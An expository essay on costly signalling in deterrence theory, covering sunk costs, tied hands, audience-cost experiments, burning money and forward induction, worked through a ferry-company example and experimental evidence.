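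With sunk costs, resolute defenders must spend enough that ordinary ones won't copy them. An ordinary defender would average 9.4 before the expense if it copied them and 4 if it spent nothing, so resolute defenders must spend at least 5.4. That leaves them with at most 3.7, and the average across both types is about 3.9. But fights occur in only one case in forty, because only resolute defenders fight the determined challengers. A defender that ties its hands loses less, because it never incurs the penalty if it stands firm. Tying hands leads to more fights, however, because ordinary defenders, who would otherwise have yielded to a determined challenger, now resist.

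Real measures often impose a sunk cost and tie hands at the same time. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Slantchev points out that a state has to pay for mobilising its army whatever happens, but that mobilising also makes it more likely to win a war. This ties the state's hands by making fighting more attractive, rather than by making yielding less attractive. The ferry company could tie its hands in the same way by buying a faster boat, if the boat raised its payoff from a fare war from 1 to more than 4. Slantchev's model includes both effects, and bluffing is possible in equilibrium, so Fearon's conclusion that leaders never bluff may not apply to mobilisation, the most familiar military signal.

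### Whether leaders pay for backing down

The argument for tied hands in foreign policy depends on audience costs being real. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided what he describes as the first direct evidence of them, using experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. In such experiments, researchers describe a crisis to every respondent, then randomly vary whether the leader escalates and backs down or stays out from the start. Any difference in approval is the audience cost of escalating and then backing down. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. They rose with the level of escalation and were especially evident among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

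It is less clear what the respondents were punishing. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post by researchers on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that comparing leaders who back down with leaders who stay out biases experiments towards finding audience costs. One difficulty is that the leader who backs down has also threatened force, and some citizens may dislike him for that alone. That disapproval cannot tie his hands, because it comes from making the threat and going to war would not remove it. Only the disapproval he could avoid by following through counts towards *a*.

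Tomz tentatively suggested that citizens disapprove of leaders who back down because they care about the international reputation of their country or leader. Researchers writing on Duck of Minerva tested this by also asking Americans about foreign leaders. Respondents disapproved of backing down whatever the leader's nationality, which is hard to explain as concern for America's reputation.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) reasoned in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that if people dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Their survey experiment found that they did. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a 2021 replication, again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. A leader who wants to convince an adversary of his restraint may therefore find that a public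 promise binds him less than a public threat would.

The wording of the threat also matters. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear weapons, cites an experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which leaders lost more support by backing down from explicit nuclear threats than from ambiguous ones. This agrees with Schelling's advice to leave no loopholes.

These results suggest that the penalty for backing down, *a* in the deterrence game, is greater than 0, but none establishes that it is greater than 3, as it must be to bind. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, makes this objection to Tomz's experiments, which did not compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. To make that comparison, two large survey experiments that he reports measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A leader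 might lose more support by fighting an unpopular war than by making an empty threat, and the domestic audience would then be a reason to back down. *The accountability of politicians in international crises* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that whether voters punish a leader for backing down instead of fighting depends on the status quo and on how costly the war would be.

Critics who looked for audience costs in historical crises found few, and no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Publics did care about national honour and a reputation for resolve, but largely whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. If that is right, a leader who never threatened anything would be punished almost as much for giving way, and the threat itself would add little to *a*. The historical record isn't conclusive, because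 leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making threats they might abandon, so the largest audience costs would appear in it least often.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* approaches that problem by fitting a game-theoretic model to data on disputes to estimate what would happen if a country's audience costs rose. It treats each pair of countries as two cases, one for each country's behaviour towards the other. In 78 percent of cases, higher audience costs would make the country stand firm more often, and in 75 percent they would make its opponent back down more often. In 81 percent, they would also encourage the country to start disputes. These figures measure how often each effect appears, not its size. They also depend on the assumption that governments play something like the game in the model, which is part of what the historical critics dispute.

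Even a penalty that would stop a leader from backing down is useful only if the other side knows about it. Autocrats can face audience costs if members of the elite are able and willing to act together against a leader who backs down, but foreign governments have to be able to see this. Statistical work on military disputes suggests that democracies are no better at generating such costs than most autocracies. The historical critics also report that authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not interpret the domestic politics behind those threats as the theory predicts. Most experiments have studied citizens of the country making the threat. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) instead examines whether the public in the target country perceives the costs that a threatening leader would face.

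## Sunk costs that show what kind of agent one is

Before the rival decides, the ferry company could also spend money on something that earns it nothing, such as a fireworks display over the harbour. Economists call this burning money. The spending doesn't make a fare war any more or less attractive to the company, so the display can't work as a penalty does. It can still deter the rival, because the rival can consider what sort of company would have paid for it.

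### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives the classic example, education as a signal to employers. Employers can see how long an applicant has studied, but not how productive she will be. In the model in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, a year of education costs some people more than others, in money and effort. Suppose it costs $12,000 for people who learn easily, who are also the better workers, and $20,000 for everyone else. Suppose also that employers will pay an extra $60,000 over a career to anyone they believe learns easily. A four-year degree then costs easy learners $48,000 and everyone else $80,000, so only easy learners gain by getting one. Any degree that takes between three and five years will sort applicants correctly, even if it teaches nothing useful.

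If a degree cost everyone the same, it would not distinguish between people, because everyone would get one if it cost less than $60,000 and nobody would if it cost more. Spence told Big Think that effective signals cost less for people with a high-quality product than for people with a low-quality one. Biologists explain some animals' burdensome ornaments similarly.

The signal can also work when it costs both types the same, provided that one of them gains more from being believed. In the deterrence game, keeping the challenger out raises a resolute defender's payoff from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, and an ordinary defender's from 4 to 10, a gain of 6.

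If the types differ in neither respect, spending does not reveal which type an agent is. *Costly signaling in autocracy* considers a ruler who wants potential rebels to know that he would use violence against them. It finds that he cannot show this by giving wealth to citizens, but sometimes can by displaying force. That would make sense if giving money away is no easier for a violent ruler than for a mild one.

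### A payment between 6 and 9

Let *c* be the cost of the display, and suppose that the challenger stays out if it sees one and enters if it doesn't. An ordinary defender gets 10 − *c* by paying and 4 by not paying, so it has no reason to copy the display if

10 − *c* ≤ 4, which means *c* ≥ 6.

A resolute defender that doesn't pay has to fight an entrant and gets 1. It is willing to pay if

10 − *c* ≥ 1, which means *c* ≤ 9.

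Any payment from 6 to 9 therefore separates the types, and the challenger is right to stay out when it sees one. The resolute defender prefers to pay 6, which leaves it with 4. It gets only 1 when the challenger cannot tell the types apart, and paying 9 would leave it no better off than that. An ordinary defender is indifferent between copying a payment of 6 and not copying it, so a cautious company would pay slightly more.

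Ordinary defenders still get 4. The challenger's average rises from 2 to 3 because it now enters only against defenders that will yield. One encounter in four used to end in a fight, and now none does. Even after subtracting the burnt money, the two sides' combined average rises from 5.25 to 7.

A penalty of 2 for yielding left the resolute defender with only 3.25, and a penalty just under 3 leaves it with slightly less than 4. A defender that cannot arrange a penalty large enough to bind it therefore does better to burn 6. If it can arrange a penalty above 3, it gets 10 and should burn nothing.

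Suppose the harbour board allows only small displays, costing 2. If these always deterred challengers, every ordinary defender would put one on. In equilibrium, one ordinary defender in three bluffs, as with a weak penalty, and the challenger enters two times in three after seeing a display. Resolute defenders then get an average payoff of 2. More generally, if a display costs *c*, where *c* is below 6, they average 1 + *c*/2. Each extra unit spent reduces the chance of entry by one sixth, which saves a resolute defender 1.5 but saves an ordinary one only 1, just enough to offset the extra spending.

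Slantchev finds the same pattern in a crisis in which a state can escalate to win a concession worth 10. If escalation costs a tough state 5 and a weak state 11, no war occurs and weak states never escalate, because even certain victory would leave them at −1. If it costs a weak state 7, weak states bluff exactly as often as if escalation were free. But their opponent resists 15 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, so the risk of war falls by 70 percent.

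### Why no payment creates resolve

After spending *c*, an ordinary defender facing an entrant gets 4 − *c* from yielding and 1 − *c* from fighting, so yielding is better by 3 whatever *c* is. The display can reveal that a defender already has a policy of fighting, but it cannot give a defender any reason to adopt one.

If the challenger is certain that no resolute defenders exist, it will therefore enter whether the owner has paid 6, 60 or 600. It will conclude that the owner made a mistake or enjoys fireworks. A sunk cost can sometimes show which of several sensible plans a player has in mind, but an ordinary defender facing an entrant has only one sensible plan.

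In theory, the range from 6 to 9 depends only on what each type of defender gains, not on how common each type is. Even if only one defender in a thousand were resolute, a payment just above 6 should still convince the challenger completely.

Real challengers probably wouldn't treat every expensive display as proof of resolve, since people waste money for all sorts of reasons. Suppose that one defender in a thousand is resolute, and that one ordinary defender in a hundred puts on an expensive display for fun. Among a thousand defenders, about ten ordinary ones would put on displays, along with the one resolute defender, so a challenger who saw a display would do well to enter. If one defender in four were resolute, the displays would come from 250 resolute defenders and only seven or eight ordinary ones. Burning money is therefore a reasonable way for a fairly common type to identify itself,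 but challengers may not believe a rare type that does so.

### Choosing the rule before knowing the type

A resolute defender has to burn 6 only because an ordinary one is free to copy it. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) propose removing that freedom. In their model, before a state learns how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule that assigns a costly act to each level of resolve. The adversary sees the rule and, later, the act. The rule governs only how the state signals, so the state can still choose whether to fight if challenged.

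Without such a rule, a resolute state in the model has to burn *F*₁ω*ᴸ*, which is what a weak state could expect to gain by copying it. *F*₁ is the chance that a challenger certain of a fight would stay away, and ω*ᴸ* is the value that a weak state places on the disputed object. In the deterrence game, the product is 1 × 6. With the rule, a weak state cannot copy, so the resolute state can distinguish itself with the smallest expense that its adversary will notice.

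The ferry company might write such a rule into its articles of association before anyone knows whether next year's managers would rather fight than share the route. Each spring, an outside auditor checks and, if the managers would rather fight, buys a small newspaper notice at the company's expense. The challenger stays out if it sees the notice and enters if it doesn't. If one management in four would rather fight, the company gets almost 10 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, or about 5.5 on average. Without the rule, such managers have to burn 6 to keep the challenger out, so the company ends up with 4 either way.

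| Device | Resolute defender | Ordinary defender | Average | Encounters that end in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 25 percent |
| Penalty of 2 for yielding | 3.25 | 4 | 3.81 | 19 percent |
| Sunk cost of 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Disclosure rule with a token cost | Almost 10 | 4 | About 5.5 | None |
| Penalty above 3 for yielding | 10 | 10 | 10 | None |

Adopting the rule is a case of policy selection, but it works only because the challenger can inspect the rule. If the company had only privately resolved to act the same way, its notice would prove nothing, since any company could print one.

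### When paying is a sign of weakness

The rule costs least if the rarer type pays. When high resolve is more likely than not, Sawada and colleagues find that the best rule has the resolute state do nothing and the weak state burn the token amount. The adversary can then infer from the spending that the state will back down. This is a bad outcome for a weak state, which loses money and invites a challenge, but the state accepted that risk before it knew its type.

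With the deterrence game's fixed payoffs, a company that is probably resolute doesn't need to disclose anything, because the challenger stays out anyway. Disclosure becomes useful if challengers differ in how much a fight would hurt them. Suppose the share of challengers who stay out equals the chance they assign to a fight, and three in four defenders are resolute. If no one can signal, a quarter of challengers enter. Resolute defenders then get an average payoff of 7.75, and ordinary ones get 8.5.

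This arrangement breaks down once defenders can burn money. A resolute defender would pay 2 to be certain of deterring everyone, since that would leave it with 8. An ordinary defender would not, because it already has more than 8, so challengers can reasonably take a payment of 2 as a sign of resolve. But once resolute defenders start paying, challengers recognize those that don't pay as ordinary. Ordinary defenders then get only 4, so they do better by copying the payment. The payment needed to convince challengers therefore rises until it reaches 6, which leaves both types with 4.

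A rule under which ordinary defenders pay 0.1 and resolute ones pay nothing gives an average of about 8.5. That is 4.5 more than burning money without a rule, compared with a gain of 1.5 when only one defender in four is resolute. Sawada and colleagues also find that commitment is most valuable when high resolve is likely.

Their conclusion that a state should fully disclose its type depends on the defender's expected payoff being convex in the challenger's belief that the defender is resolute. If the payoff curves upwards in this way, the defender does better on average when the challenger knows its type than when the challenger is in doubt. They show that this condition holds for several common distributions of how much challengers value the disputed object, if that value is large on average compared with the cost of war. With the varied challengers just described, the payoff at belief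 μ is 4 + 3μ + 3μ², which is convex.

The original deterrence game violates the assumption. As the challenger's belief rises from 0 to one half, the defender's average payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, then jumps to 10. The company can exploit the jump with a rule that is not fully candid, under which the auditor prints the notice for every resolute management and for slightly under a third of ordinary ones. A fight is still more likely than not after a notice, so the challenger stays out. The notice now appears almost half the time, which raises the company's average from 5.5 to nearly 7.

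Sawada and colleagues take their method from *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2023). Under any rule, the observer forms a new belief after each act, and the average of these beliefs, weighted by how often each act occurs, must equal the initial belief. If the initial belief is one quarter, the candid rule changes it to 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, while the blurred rule changes it to roughly one half or 0, about equally often. Each act can produce only one belief because the observer has no other evidence. To find the best rule, one plots the agent's payoff from each act against the belief it produces, then finds the line between points on different acts' curves that is highest at the initial belief.

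In one of their examples, an organisation gets 1 from dismissing a grievance and 0 from remedying it. Outsiders who think it has dismissed a valid grievance can retaliate, which reduces its payoff by less than 1. If it decides case by case, it dismisses everything and suffers retaliation every time. If it can bind itself to a public procedure, and valid grievances are neither very rare nor very common, it does better to remedy some of them. It would still gain more from dismissing any single grievance, even with retaliation, but remedying some makes outsiders willing to accept the dismissals.

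Boleslavsky and Shadmehr also consider agents that can commit to free messages as well as to acts. These agents never do worse than agents that can commit only to acts, and sometimes do better. A company that could bind itself to tell the truth would not need to buy a notice, so the token cost adds almost nothing to the rule's credibility.

### War, and who enforces the rule

In the model, wars are equally frequent whether or not a state that burns money has committed to a rule. Challengers can tell resolute states from weak ones in both cases, so war occurs only when a resolute state meets a challenger that nothing can deter. Penalties large enough to bind both types cause more wars, because weak states then fight such challengers too.

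Penalties too small to bind the defender cause more wars because they allow bluffing. Challengers sometimes test a defender they suspect of bluffing and find that it was serious. Sawada and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large penalty is still best for the defender. Where none is available, they find that burning money under a rule is better than a small penalty, however likely the defender is to have high resolve. They also find that the ability to create a larger penalty can harm a state. If weak and resolved states both accept the penalty whatever its size, the challenger learns nothing more from a larger one, and weak states lose more when they back down.

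Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws could enforce the rule. The American DEFCON system already assigns visible, expensive measures to levels of threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in readiness, but he also complained that the alert was using up large quantities of spare parts. Officials can assess a level of threat from outside events, however, while a state's resolve may exist only in the minds of its leaders, who have every reason to misreport it. An ordinary defender that evaded the rule and spent 0.1 on the resolute defender's signal would gain 5.9.

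Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. In the deterrence game, a challenger who sees the notice still stays out as long as fewer than one in three ordinary defenders manage to cheat. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to later work.

Their other suggestion is an automated system that assesses resolve and carries out the costly acts, perhaps by firing off ammunition where it will hurt no one. They cite *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) as evidence that people see automation as a form of commitment. In survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the public, automated nuclear threats were more credible in some circumstances. But those systems tie a state's hands by carrying out its threat. A system that revealed its owner's weakness would have to be just as hard to switch off, and governments might be less keen to build it.

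### When the agent reports its own type

Suppose the auditor cannot discover what the managers want and has to ask them. In *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, Liu and Yu (2026) study this intermediate degree of commitment. The sender binds itself to a mediator, such as a smart contract, a program that executes an agreement automatically. The mediator receives the sender's report, passes a message to the receiver and burns some of the sender's money, and the receiver can see how much. The sender can lie in its report but cannot change how the mediator responds to it.

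Liu and Yu assume that the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, so every type of sender gains equally from a favourable response. Burning money is then useless to a sender with no power to commit, because any payment large enough to stop other types from copying it uses up the whole benefit of being believed. A sender with full commitment power does not need to burn money, because it can commit directly to how much it reveals. Burning money can therefore help only a sender with partial commitment power.

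A variation on the deterrence game shows how. Both types now get 4 whenever a challenger enters, so deterrence is worth 6 to each, and one defender in four is still resolute. Voluntary burning leaves both types with 4. Now suppose the defender reports its type to a mediator. If the report is "ordinary", the mediator tells the challenger "resolute" slightly less than one time in three. If the report is "resolute", the mediator always says "resolute", but one time in a hundred it also burns about 400 of the defender's money. When the challenger hears "resolute" and sees no money burnt, the defender is still slightly more likely than not to be resolute, so the challenger stays out. Either report gives the defender a little under 6 on average, so neither type gains by lying. With full commitment, the average would be close to 7.

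The large, rare loss makes the common message believable. Liu and Yu show that the best arrangements generally take this form, where some messages persuade and others require the sender to burn as much money as the budget allows. The budget is a practical limit, since a company worth 50 cannot credibly expose itself to a loss of 400.

### How people judge costly signals

These models assume that observers draw the right conclusions from what an agent spends. Quek (2016) tested this assumption in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* with controlled experiments, some of which were games played for money. He randomly assigned some players high resolve, and they were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But their opponents were no more likely to give way after a costly signal than without one, so the resolute players lost money on a signal that was informative.

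Quek (2020) later compared sunk and tied-hands costs with two further kinds in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Instalment costs fall due over time whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. The sender incurs reducible costs at once but recovers some or all of them if it carries out the threat. One of Quek's examples is moving civilians away from a likely battlefield, which saves lives if war comes but is otherwise a wasted expense. President Kennedy did this when he evacuated military families from Guantánamo in 1962.

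Unlike a sunk cost, a reducible cost can create resolve. Suppose a defender incurs a cost *r* and recovers all of it by fighting. An ordinary defender facing an entrant then gets 4 − *r* from yielding and 1 from fighting, so it will fight if *r* exceeds 3, and the challenger stays out. With *r* just above 3, both types end up with slightly less than 7. They would get 10 with a penalty of the same size, because the penalty is never incurred if no challenger enters.

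In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read about a country that threatened war unless another withdrew from a disputed territory. He randomly varied the kind of cost and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Respondents then judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat, and their answers were scored from 0 to 6.

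| Kind of cost | Score at cost 0 | Score at cost 2 | Score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat significantly more credible than a costless one, but the difference for high instalment costs was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.147). A low cost helped only if it was reducible. With the other three kinds, the average score was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, but not significantly so.

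Quek connects the failure of low costs with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender lacks the resolve to send a bigger one. The deterrence game supports this if the defender can choose how much to burn. Resolute defenders would burn 6, so a challenger that saw a defender burn 2 would conclude that it faced an ordinary one. Quek's respondents could see that the scale went up to 10, and may have reasoned the same way.

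The comparison between kinds of cost is less reliable. When the cost was 0, the scores for the four threats still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have influenced people considerably. Reducible costs appear to work so well partly because they started from the lowest score. At a cost of 10, threats with reducible costs and threats with tied-hands costs were almost equally credible.

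People with more political experience seem to judge such signals much as Mechanical Turk respondents do, even though those respondents don't decide whether to go to war. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a country seemed to these politicians and to the public. Costly signals may look more effective in such surveys than in Quek's earlier games because survey respondents give opinions about someone else's dispute, whereas Quek's players had to decide whether to give way themselves.

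It is also unclear how often states burn money to signal resolve. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) examined the examples that international relations scholars commonly give and found almost no clear-cut cases. Even mobilisation, the usual example, is partly a way of tying hands. A government has little reason to spend money only to send a signal when it could spend it on something useful in a fight.

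Reich, a political scientist at Yale, offers a more radical explanation: resolved states don't bother with costly signals. He argues that a crisis itself reveals each side's resolve, because the longer it lasts, the clearer it becomes that neither will end it. States then take a rival's investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. A challenger that reasoned this way would also take the ferry company's fireworks as a sign of hesitation, and be encouraged by them.

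## Sunk costs that show what one will do next

Burning money cannot make an ordinary defender fight, because yielding is its only sensible reply to entry. In other games, a player has several sensible plans, and the other players cannot tell which one it will follow. A sunk cost might then reveal the plan, even if everyone already knows exactly what the player wants. Game theorists use the term "forward induction" for inferring what a player will do next from the assumption that its earlier costly act was rational.

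### The option of burning 2

*Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) begins with two players who want to coordinate but disagree about how. Suppose a ferry company and a bus company carry the same passengers, and each must choose between the north pier and the south pier without knowing the other's choice. If both choose north, the ferry company gets 5 and the bus company gets 1. If both choose south, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose different piers, passengers can't transfer between boat and bus, and both companies get 0. Meeting at either pier is an equilibrium, so backward reasoning doesn't determine which pier they will choose.

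Now suppose that only the ferry company can burn 2 in public before the two companies choose. If it burned 2 and then went south, it would end up with −1 at best. Keeping its money and going south would have guaranteed it at least 0, so burning and then going south is a mistake whatever the bus company does. If the bus company sees the money burn and believes the ferry company is rational, it will conclude that the ferry company is going north and will go north too, because 1 is better than 0. The ferry company can therefore guarantee itself 3 by burning.

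In the second step, suppose the ferry company burns nothing. By doing so it passes up a guaranteed 3, and it cannot get more than 1 by going south. Its choice makes sense only if it is going north and hopes for 5. The bus company can work this out, so it goes north, and the ferry company gets its 5 without burning anything. Ben-Porath and Dekel admit that "signal" is a loose word for this, because the bus company draws its conclusion from what the ferry company could have done.

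Burning any amount from one sixth to 4 would work here, not only 2. If the ferry company burned more than 4, it would end up with less than the 1 it might get by going south without burning anything, so the second step would fail. The lower limit is one sixth because the company can secure an average of five sixths without burning, by choosing north at random with probability one sixth. If it burned less than one sixth, it might still be planning to go south and finish with more than five sixths.

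### Why the steps must be small

The formal version of this argument is the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. One removes every weakly dominated strategy, checks the remaining strategies again, and repeats this until none is weakly dominated.

Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that the argument works for any two-player game with finitely many actions if the player who can burn money prefers one outcome to every other, and the other player's action in that outcome is strictly his best reply. If she alone can burn money, and can do so in steps smaller than the difference between her best and second-best payoffs, only her favourite outcome survives the deletion, and she burns nothing.

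A game in which the players have the same interests shows why the size of the steps matters. Both get 90 if they coordinate on one action, 72 if they coordinate on the other, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. By choosing at random in the right proportions, the first player can secure an average of 40 whatever the second does. If she can burn only one fixed amount, that amount must be at least 32 to rule out the plan of burning and then playing for 72. But burning 32 leaves her with at most 58, which is less than 72, so the argument can go no further because a player who burns nothing might still be playing for 72.

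If she can burn any multiple of 10, the argument works its way down from the largest useful amount.

| Amount burned | Most she can get by then playing for 72 | What she can already secure another way | What this amount therefore guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40, by choosing at random | 50 |
| 30 | 42 | 50, by burning 40 | 60 |
| 20 | 52 | 60, by burning 30 | 70 |
| 10 | 62 | 70, by burning 20 | 80 |
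| 0 | 72 | 80, by burning 10 | 90 |

In each row, playing for 72 would bring her less than she can already guarantee herself, so the second player concludes that she is playing for 90. With steps of 20 this reasoning would fail, because burning 40 would still guarantee her 50, but she could get 52 by burning 20 and playing for 72.

This is a lot to ask of the second player. To be confident that a first player who has burned nothing is playing for 90, he has to follow five rounds of inference about amounts she could have burned but didn't, and trust that she expects him to. The argument also works only if the list of actions is finite. If both players name a number between 0 and 1 and each receives that number when they match, burning 0.3 shows only that the first player will name something above 0.3.

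Van Damme's *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* had independently suggested adding a stage where players may burn money, with a similar example, before Ben-Porath and Dekel wrote their paper. His main subject was stability, a demanding standard for equilibria that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had proposed partly to capture forward induction. He argued that stability does not fully capture it. In some games where a player can take a sure payoff instead of playing, an equilibrium in which the player takes it is stable even though forward induction would reject it.

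### When the other player can burn money too

Ben-Porath and Dekel raise the most serious objection to their own result, which is that usually both players can burn money. Suppose the bus company can burn 2 after seeing what the ferry company has done and before either chooses a pier.

If the bus company burns 2 and goes north, it ends up with −1 at best, so by the same reasoning its burning shows that it is going south. Whatever the ferry company burned earlier is gone, and it now does better to go south as well. The ferry company's own burning no longer shows that it will go north, because it might have planned to go north only if the bus company didn't reply. The second step then works for the bus company too, so the company that can signal last has the advantage. Here the bus company can get 5 without burning anything, which leaves the ferry company with 1, or with −1 if it burned 2 first.

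The objection applies to any signal of a future action, including giving up an alternative. In a game that Ben-Porath and Dekel take from Kohlberg and Mertens, the first player can accept a sure 2 or play the coordination game with payoffs of 5 and 1. Refusing the 2 makes sense only if she is playing for 5, so the second player should coordinate on the outcome that gives her 5. But if he can burn 2 after she refuses, he can show that he is playing for his own 5. She would then get only 1, so she does better by taking the 2 at the start.

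Burning can fail to secure cooperation even between players who want the same thing. In another of their examples, which resembles Aumann's game of the two hunters, both players get 9 if they cooperate and 6 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 7. When just one player can burn 1.5, forward induction leads both to cooperate. When both can burn 1.5 at the same time, forward induction allows an outcome in which both burn and neither then cooperates, leaving each with 4.5. This is possible because each might have expected cooperation only if she alone burned.

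So a player needs some way to make sure she signals last, and the theory doesn't explain how she would get it. Signals of type don't have this problem, because the other side's reply can change a player's plan but not her type, so it doesn't undo the evidence of her type. A resolute defender that has burned 6 still prefers to fight, even if the challenger then burns money too.

One act can sometimes show both what someone is like and what they will do next. Ben-Porath and Dekel adapt Spence's model of education so that the worker and the firm bargain by naming wages at the same time. An able worker is worth 2 to the firm and any other worker is worth 1. Education costs able workers half as much as it costs others, and wages rise in steps of 0.1. In the only outcome that passes their test, able workers buy one unit of education and receive 1.9, while the others buy none and receive 0.9. The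 education shows who is able, and buying slightly more would also show what wage the worker will demand. For example, a less able worker who expected only 0.5 could buy 0.05 of education, which would make sense only if she were about to ask for at least 0.6. The firm would rather pay that than lose her. The result depends on the firm having no way to signal in reply.

### Threats the agent would rather not carry out

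None of this helps the ordinary defender in the deterrence game. "Burn, then yield" weakly dominates "burn, then fight", because the two plans differ only if the challenger enters, and yielding is then better for the defender. A challenger that reasons by forward induction therefore rules out "burn, then fight" in the first round of elimination and enters.

Ben-Porath and Dekel's theorem doesn't apply, because the defender has no single favourite combination of plans. If the challenger stays out, the defender gets 10 whether it planned to fight or yield. In the game with two piers, by contrast, the ferry company wants to go north if it expects the bus company to go there. When it burns money, it only has to convince the bus company which of two self-enforcing plans it is following.

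If the deterrence game is changed, a sunk cost can show what a player will do next. Suppose a rival that has launched its boat can still withdraw it at once, losing only the 1 it spent on the launch. The rival decides whether to stay and, at the same moment, the company decides whether to fight. When the rival leaves, the company gets 8 if it has cut its fares, because it wins extra passengers. It gets 5 if it has yielded, because it has already given up some of its moorings. Each cell shows the company's payoff first.

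| | Rival stays | Rival withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Company yields | 4, 4 | 5, −1 |
| Company fights | 1, −4 | 8, −1 |

Fighting is now the company's best choice if it expects the rival to withdraw, so the game after entry has two equilibria. If neither firm burns money, forward induction favours the rival. A rival that meant to withdraw would have done better not to enter, so its entry shows it means to stay, and the company yields.

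Now suppose the company can burn 1.5 after the launch, before the two decide. If it burned and then yielded, it would have at most 3.5, less than the 4 or more it could have had by yielding without burning. Burning therefore shows that it will fight. The rival withdraws, and the company has 6.5 instead of 4. A rival that foresees this expects to lose 1 by entering, so it stays out, and the company gets its 10 without burning anything. But the deterrence depends on the rival being unable to burn something in reply. If it could, it might regain the advantage.

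### Burning money in the laboratory

Real people may not connect burning money with the decision that follows. Ben-Porath and Dekel note Ariel Rubinstein's concern that people do not see some costly signals, including burning money, as relevant to the game. A bus company that watched a fireworks display might not see what the display had to do with piers.

Experiments support forward induction more strongly when a player gives up a sure payoff in order to play. Players who do so are more likely to get the outcome they prefer. The evidence is weaker when players can burn money instead. In one set of experiments, first movers benefited substantially when the players moved in sequence, but not when they chose complete strategies from a table. First movers burned money only about 6 percent of the time, and they did about as well when their opening choice was between two identical games, with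 nothing to burn. Their advantage therefore seems to have come from moving first rather than from the option of burning money.

A later experiment in Wrocław tried to separate the two explanations and to make the reasoning easier to follow. After two rounds of training, ninety-six students played for sets of coloured shapes on a screen. In the main game, the first mover could burn one point, and then both players chose a large or a small set at the same time. If they chose different sets, each received everything in the chosen set, so each wanted the large set for themselves. In the control version, the first mover pressed one of two keys without knowing which burned the point, so the choice could not reveal a plan.

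When first movers could choose deliberately, they burned the point in 37.5 percent of rounds. They got their preferred outcome in 38 percent of the rounds in which they burned it and in 12 percent of the other rounds. In the control version, burning had much less effect on what either player did next. Eye tracking was used on one player in each group of six. Second movers looked at the game the first mover had turned down in 62.5 percent of rounds when the choice was deliberate, but in only 14 percent when it was blind. When second movers looked, deliberate burning raised the frequency of the first mover's preferred outcome from about 4 percent to 69 percent, though these figures come from few observations.

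This is good evidence that people can read an intention into a sacrifice, but weaker evidence that the sacrifice is worthwhile. At the overall frequencies, the first mover gave up 1 point by burning and gained at most 0.91 points on average in return.

The experiment also gives little support to the claim that the option to burn is valuable even when no one uses it. First movers who chose not to burn got their preferred outcome in 12 percent of rounds, slightly more often than the 8 percent in the control version. But the outcome that favoured their opponents occurred in half of these rounds, compared with 41 percent in the training rounds, where no one could burn anything. Perhaps opponents took a refusal to burn as a sign that the first mover would settle for the small set, although in theory they should have concluded the opposite.

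When researchers questioned players in a game with a sure alternative, they found that many first movers understood what giving up that alternative could signal but weren't confident that their partners would understand it too. It can help to let the first mover also say what she plans to do. In one experiment, burning money worked as intended when she could do this, although players burned money much less often when the cost rose even slightly.

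The idea of an unused option fits the evidence better in games where both players prefer the same outcome. In experiments on a game like that of the two hunters, players who were charged a small amount per message sent far fewer messages, yet they could still coordinate on the better outcome about as often as players who could send messages free. Forward induction would predict this if players took silence as a sign that the other player saw no need to pay for a message.

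Forward induction predicts behaviour less well when it conflicts with an outcome that already looks natural or safe. *An experiment on forward vs. backward induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2016) tested a game with a sure alternative, in which backward reasoning from the less risky equilibrium contradicted forward induction. Backward reasoning described the players' behaviour better.

Experiments on market entry come closest to the ferry company's position. In one game, forward induction favoured the entrant and affected most participants' behaviour, but the incumbent still tended to keep the market. In another, the incumbent could first invest in extra capacity to deter entry. Even when it hadn't invested, it usually kept the market to itself, apparently because players thought moving first was an advantage in itself.

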